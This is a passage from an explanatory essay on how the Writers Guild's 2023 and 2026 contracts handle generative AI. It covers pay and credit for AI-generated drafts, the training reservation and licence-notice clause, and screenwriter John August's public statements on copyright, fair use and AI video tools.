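| A writer choosing to use AI | Not listed | Not mentioned | Allowed if the company consents |
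| Training AI on covered scripts | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Guild reserves the right to object |

In addition to the rules, the companies agreed to meet with the Guild to discuss their use of AI. They had first offered these meetings in place of rules.

Members ratified the contract in October 2023. They voted on the whole package after nearly five months without work, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the AI terms.

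### What the AI terms do

The full terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which the WGA (2023) published with worked examples. In one of them, a company gives Writer A a complete AI-generated screenplay and tells her to rewrite it. She is in effect the first writer, so the company must pay her the minimum for a screenplay, not a rewrite, plus the supplement due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material when the Guild decides her credit, and it can't disqualify her from separated rights. If the company then hires Writer B to revise her script, B gets the rewrite fee, and A's script counts in deciding B's credit.

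This removes the saving in the heist example. A studio can still generate a script, and the example assumes that some will. The Guild's summary of the rule, that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", is closer to a definition than a ban. A chatbot's output doesn't count as literary material, and the rules on pay and credit start to matter when the company gives that text to a writer. The studios' concern about copyright may do more than Article 72 to discourage them from filming a script that no person has worked on.

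The pay and credit rules also apply only to AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". Without that condition, a published novel that turned out to be AI-generated could lose its status as source material. But the condition might also tempt a studio to publish an AI-written story as a cheap e-book and then hire someone to adapt it. The companies promised not to publish AI material to evade the rule, but the Guild would have to show that this was their purpose.

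If the company consents, a writer can use AI herself, and what she writes with its help counts as literary material even if it incorporates AI text. The same paragraph from ChatGPT can therefore have a different status depending on whether the writer or the studio generated it. This fits August's original hope that AI would be a tool "used *by* writers", like a spellchecker, and not a replacement for them. The writer must also follow the company's policies, and the company can refuse consent if her use of AI might weaken the copyright. It can't make her use ChatGPT to write, but it can require her to use AI software that checks for plagiarism.

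That control is the basis of the main criticism. LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a labour-relations consultancy, argues that the AI article protects studios as much as writers, and that the union didn't necessarily win it through negotiation. The first claim is fair on writers' own use of AI, but much less convincing on pay and credit, where all the new obligations fall on the companies. The second is hard to reconcile with the sequence of offers. On 1 May the studios had rejected the Guild's whole AI proposal and offered meetings instead. By 11 August, more than three months into the strike, they had accepted most of it. We can't tell how much of that change was due to the strike and how much to the studios realising they needed human authors for copyright reasons.

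Press coverage was more favourable. Coyle (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that writers had secured "significant guardrails" in one of the first major labour battles over generative AI.

### Training

The Guild did not get the ban it sought on AI training. Article 72 describes the law on generative AI as uncertain and leaves each side free to argue its case later. For example, it lets a writer who has kept certain rights in her script under the MBA, or the Guild on her behalf, claim that training AI on the script falls within those rights.

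The reservation is much weaker than the proposed ban, which the Guild could have enforced as an explicit promise. To enforce the reservation, the Guild would first have to persuade an arbitrator or a court that such a promise already exists, either in the law or in older contract language written without AI in mind. Writers usually can't sue for copyright infringement themselves, because most screenplays are works made for hire.

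The original proposal would have stopped the studios from training AI on Guild members' scripts, but it would not have bound AI companies that had never signed the MBA. To act against such a company, writers would usually need the help of the studio that owned the script. In December 2024 the Guild asked for that help in a letter to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. According to the WGAW's *Artificial Intelligence*, the letter called on them to stop the "AI theft of writers' work".

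## Statements on AI and the 2026 contract

In October 2023, more than a year before that letter, August spoke for the Guild when he accused AI companies of theft in remarks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition. He had prepared the remarks with Guild staff. On his blog and podcast, where he speaks for himself, he has been much less sure that writers should fight over training at all. He later had to bargain over the subject as co-chair of the committee that negotiated the Guild's 2026 contract.

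### Remarks to federal agencies, 2023

August made his first federal appearance on AI at the US Copyright Office on 17 May 2023, in the third week of the strike. Speakers for the directors' union, the studios' trade association and the broadcasters took part in the same session. Screenwriters rarely own the copyright in their scripts, which put them in an odd position there. In *AI and Copyright* (August, 2023), August said that the purpose of copyright had been to protect authors from "appropriation and theft". He asked the Office to remember the human authors "and not just the corporations who employ them".

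This argument is weak as a reading of the law, because US law treats the employer as the author of a work made for hire. It is better as a policy argument, since a studio could license its scripts to an AI company for a good price while the writers got nothing. August also told the Office that writers have a stake in scripts they don't own, because the Guild has negotiated residuals and other rights in them.

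At the FTC's online round table on 4 October 2023, a week after the strike ended, August said the companies behind large language models had taken writers' words without permission, credit or payment, and called this "theft, not fair use". Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the copy's purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

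August also argued that AI could compete unfairly with writers. Copyright doesn't protect style, so a screenwriter can't stop others from imitating hers. In *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI* (August, 2023), he compared writers to "tiny businesses" that each sell a distinctive voice, and argued that a chatbot that writes "in the style of" a particular writer competes against her with "stolen goods". He credited FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya with the suggestion that this could be an unfair method of competition. As evidence, he said that authors were already finding AI-generated knock-offs of their work on Amazon. But a fake that uses an author's name to attract buyers would mislead them whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the example does little to show that imitating a style is unfair.

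August wanted the government to act because Google, Facebook and OpenAI were doing most of the work on AI, and the Guild's contract covers only film and television studios. According to Orrick's *FTC roundtable on generative AI and the creative economy* (2023), a law firm's summary of the event, participants wanted AI companies to ask creators for permission first instead of leaving them to opt out. In late 2024, after the presidential election, August said he couldn't see the FTC tackling the question under the new administration.

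### Fair use in the courts

Courts have since given the fair-use claim mixed support. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI models trained on books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of market harm. He also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

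Chhabria's reasoning is close to August's point about tiny businesses, although August was talking about competition law. Alsup rejected the same reasoning, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court ruled that the AI company Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a legal search tool that it hoped would compete with Westlaw. But the court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times noted in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). "Theft, not fair use" is therefore too sweeping a description of the law. It fits the use of pirated copies much better than training itself. None of the three cases was about film or television scripts.

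### Sora

August's own posts focus more on jobs than on copyright. In February 2024, when OpenAI announced Sora, which made video from written descriptions, a television writer texted him to ask whether it was time to be petrified. August said no. In *A few thoughts on Sora* (August, 2024), he expected to see it first in commercials and thought it would be useful for planning shots. A feature-length story seemed much harder to him, because writers, directors and actors know why they are making each choice. He didn't think software could do that "without consciousness". He gave no argument for this claim, and a system might learn to keep a story coherent without being conscious.

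August's practical worries have held up better. Sora could alter existing footage as well as make new scenes, so a studio might use it to restore an old film or to redo A Few Good Men with Muppets. August asked who would decide when a restoration becomes a remake, for which the original writer gets paid. Sora's output was also hard to classify because it could look like live action without being filmed. If studios could call it animation, they would not have to hire Guild writers. August had pointed out the same gap in the contract in his 2013 flowchart on residuals.

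OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024 and had shut it down by April 2026. That month, TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported that a partnership between OpenAI and Disney had ended along with Sora. August's questions about remakes and animation apply equally to Sora's competitors.

### "They Ate Our Scripts"

In late 2024 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that companies including Apple, Meta and Anthropic had trained AI on dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The dialogue came from a website of subtitles that people had extracted from discs and streams. That December, August and Mazin discussed the news in the Scriptnotes episode *They Ate Our Scripts* (August and Mazin, 2025).

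August sympathised with writers' anger but thought much of it was misdirected. He distinguished between training a model and what the model produces. If someone feeds a model all of Robert Frost's poems and asks for another, he argued, the fake poem is the plagiarism: "It's the output that is plagiarism, not the input." He expected the courts to make a similar distinction. He said a lawsuit over copying works for training would probably fail, and a copyright owner would have to show that the output was the problem.

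This is very different from what he had told the FTC the year before. Both statements can be sincere, since one was the union's position and the other was August's guess about how judges would rule. His guess was closer to the 2025 rulings, but he overlooked how a company got its copies, the issue that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

August then imagined a writer who could look inside a model and see that none of her work was there. Mazin said this wouldn't change how writers felt, and August agreed. If they are right, writers mainly fear being replaced, and taking their scripts out of the training data would not prevent that. August thought a model trained without any Guild member's writing would be slightly worse, but that "a slightly worse AI would still eat your job". He offered no evidence that the difference would be slight, but his argument requires only that the model remain good enough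 to replace writers.

August considered the demands angry writers might make, which were to shut down the models, pay the writers or ban such training in future. He didn't think any of them was achievable. He was impatient with calls for the Guild to do more, and said a giant lawsuit would waste its money. He called the whole fight "a dumb hill to die on" and considered it a distraction from more useful fights about writers' work. He preferred that writers defend the protections they had and decide for themselves which AI tools to use.

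Mazin was more resigned, comparing his position to that of the man who stood in front of the tanks in Tiananmen Square. He thought screenwriters control only whether to sign over the copyright in their original work. If the studios wanted to replace writers and audiences liked the results, he said, no union contract would help, because "the WGA isn't Batman". August agreed that individual writers were powerless but still saw some use in the contract and in professional standards.

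Both men were too pessimistic about payment for future AI training. The Guild has no contract with an AI company that scrapes subtitles, but it does have one with a studio that sells such a company a licence. In 2026 August's committee bargained over payment for these licences.

### Veo 3 and August's "red line"

In 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates video with matching speech. August began *The Old New Video Problem* (August and Mazin, 2025), an episode from that June, with a history of cheap formats. A seven-minute Tom and Jerry cartoon had cost $35,000 to $50,000. With static backgrounds and repeated walking movements, the same producers could make half an hour of television for about $30,000, which led to shows like The Flintstones. August's latest example was "verticals", soap operas made for phones, with episodes that last a minute or two.

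The history of these formats is only partly reassuring, because they all still employed people. Recent film-school graduates were getting their first jobs on verticals, and August thought AI could already generate the same material easily. He said this would be bad for people trying to learn a trade on set, even if somebody still had to write the lines.

August said that in his own productions, any newsreader who speaks dialogue he has written must be played by an actor he has cast, which he called "a red line for me". He was undecided about using AI footage on a television far in the background, where he might otherwise have licensed stock footage. Mazin had no objection to AI crowds and landscapes, since visual effects companies already generate them with software. He objected to using AI earlier in the process, because a polished preview would put somebody else's version of his show in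 his head before he had made his own. When August wondered whether, within five years, studios would expect writers to bring AI-generated footage to pitches, Mazin suggested bringing a screenplay instead.

August uses chatbots to look things up. In June 2025, a listener scolded him for relying on ChatGPT when he said on the podcast that tourism was 20 to 25 per cent of Egypt's economy. August checked his chat history and found that ChatGPT's answer had been 10 to 12 per cent, so the mistake was his. The listener had a source for 8.1 per cent, and August found another for 24. His company designed Highland Pro's /lookup feature for the same kind of use.

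### The 2026 negotiations

On 7 November 2025 the WGA (2025) named August and the television showrunner Danielle Sanchez-Witzel co-chairs of its negotiating committee. Ellen Stutzman, executive director of the WGA West, was chief negotiator. The Guild and the studios reached a deal in early April 2026, after about three weeks of talks and without a strike.

Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. The Guild's health fund had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years, and the studios offered much larger contributions in their first proposal. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* also credits a more constructive approach on both sides, with Greg Hessinger as the AMPTP's new president. It reports that 1,319 Guild-covered television writing jobs disappeared between 2023 and 2024. Those losses would have made another long strike hard to sustain.

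The WGA expects the deal to bring the health fund at least $321 million, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In return, writers accepted higher premiums and a four-year contract. A single writer on the main plan, who pays no premium now, will pay at least $75 a month from 2027.

The contract also made progress on free work and one-step deals, which August had campaigned against while on the Guild's board. The guarantee of a second paid step now covers screenwriters who earn up to 225 per cent of the minimum for a first draft, up from 200 per cent. Studios must also tell producers that only the person named in a writer's contract can ask for a rewrite.

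Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 per cent, according to the WGA (2026). It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030.

### The AI clause

The 2026 contract keeps all the AI rules from 2023. Studios do not seem to have tested them much. Written By, the WGA West's magazine, reported that the Guild had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that they were generating scripts with AI or giving writers AI material to work on. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since the Guild relies heavily on what studios disclose and members report. The magazine also told writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings on Zoom, because a transcript gives the company written material.

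The new rule requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

If Sony, which owns Columbia Pictures, licensed Big Fish to an AI company for training, Sony would have to tell the Guild, and the Guild could ask for part of the fee to go to August. Sony could refuse and go ahead with the licence, because the contract sets no payment and gives August no veto. The Guild could still argue that the training infringed his existing contractual rights, a claim that the 2023 terms left open. The notice would help the Guild make that claim by alerting it to the licence.

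The clause doesn't apply to an AI company that takes subtitles without permission, because there is no licence to report. It probably doesn't cover a studio that trains a private model on its own scripts either.

The Guild still has no ban on training, though some reports made the clause sound much stronger than it is. AIography, a newsletter, wrote that the deal would "prevent studios from training AI on writers' scripts without consent or compensation". It also reported that August had confirmed that training restrictions were a top priority in the talks. If so, the Guild got much less than it wanted.

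People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the AMPTP refused to set a payment because no studio was about to sign a licensing deal. The collapse of Disney's partnership with OpenAI was a factor. The two sides also had no going rate, but the Guild may find it harder to win a share later, once studios have signed licences without giving writers a share and got used to keeping the whole fee. Keyser had given a similar warning about streaming.

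### Four years without new rules

Hollywood contracts had run for three years since the 1940s. The studios first asked for a five-year contract, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026), which describes the longer term as the Guild's main concession in exchange for health funding.

The 2026 contract runs for four years, though August himself had made the best argument against a longer term in 2022, when he said AI was improving too fast to wait three years for the next contract. A lot can happen in that time. OpenAI announced, released and shut down Sora during the previous three-year contract.

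Critics on the left objected to the whole settlement. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) called the writers' and actors' contracts "a coordinated betrayal by union bureaucracies". The charge of betrayal is hard to sustain when nine in ten voting members approved the deal, but the worry about AI does not depend on that charge.

August presented the terms to his listeners on 10 April 2026 in *The 2026 MBA* (August, 2026), a special episode of Scriptnotes released six days before voting opened. His committee had approved the deal unanimously. In their memo to members, the Guild's leaders called the rescue of the health plan their "most significant accomplishment". The trade is easy to defend because the health fund was already losing money, while income from AI licences was still hypothetical.

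The directors also agreed to a four-year term, as WGAU's *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026) reported, and so did the actors. In SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the actors' union told members it had accepted the extra year only after the employers made it worthwhile. How much writers lose from the longer term will depend on how many AI licences the studios sign before May 2030. The Guild can ask for a share of each one, but it has promised not to strike while the contract is in force.
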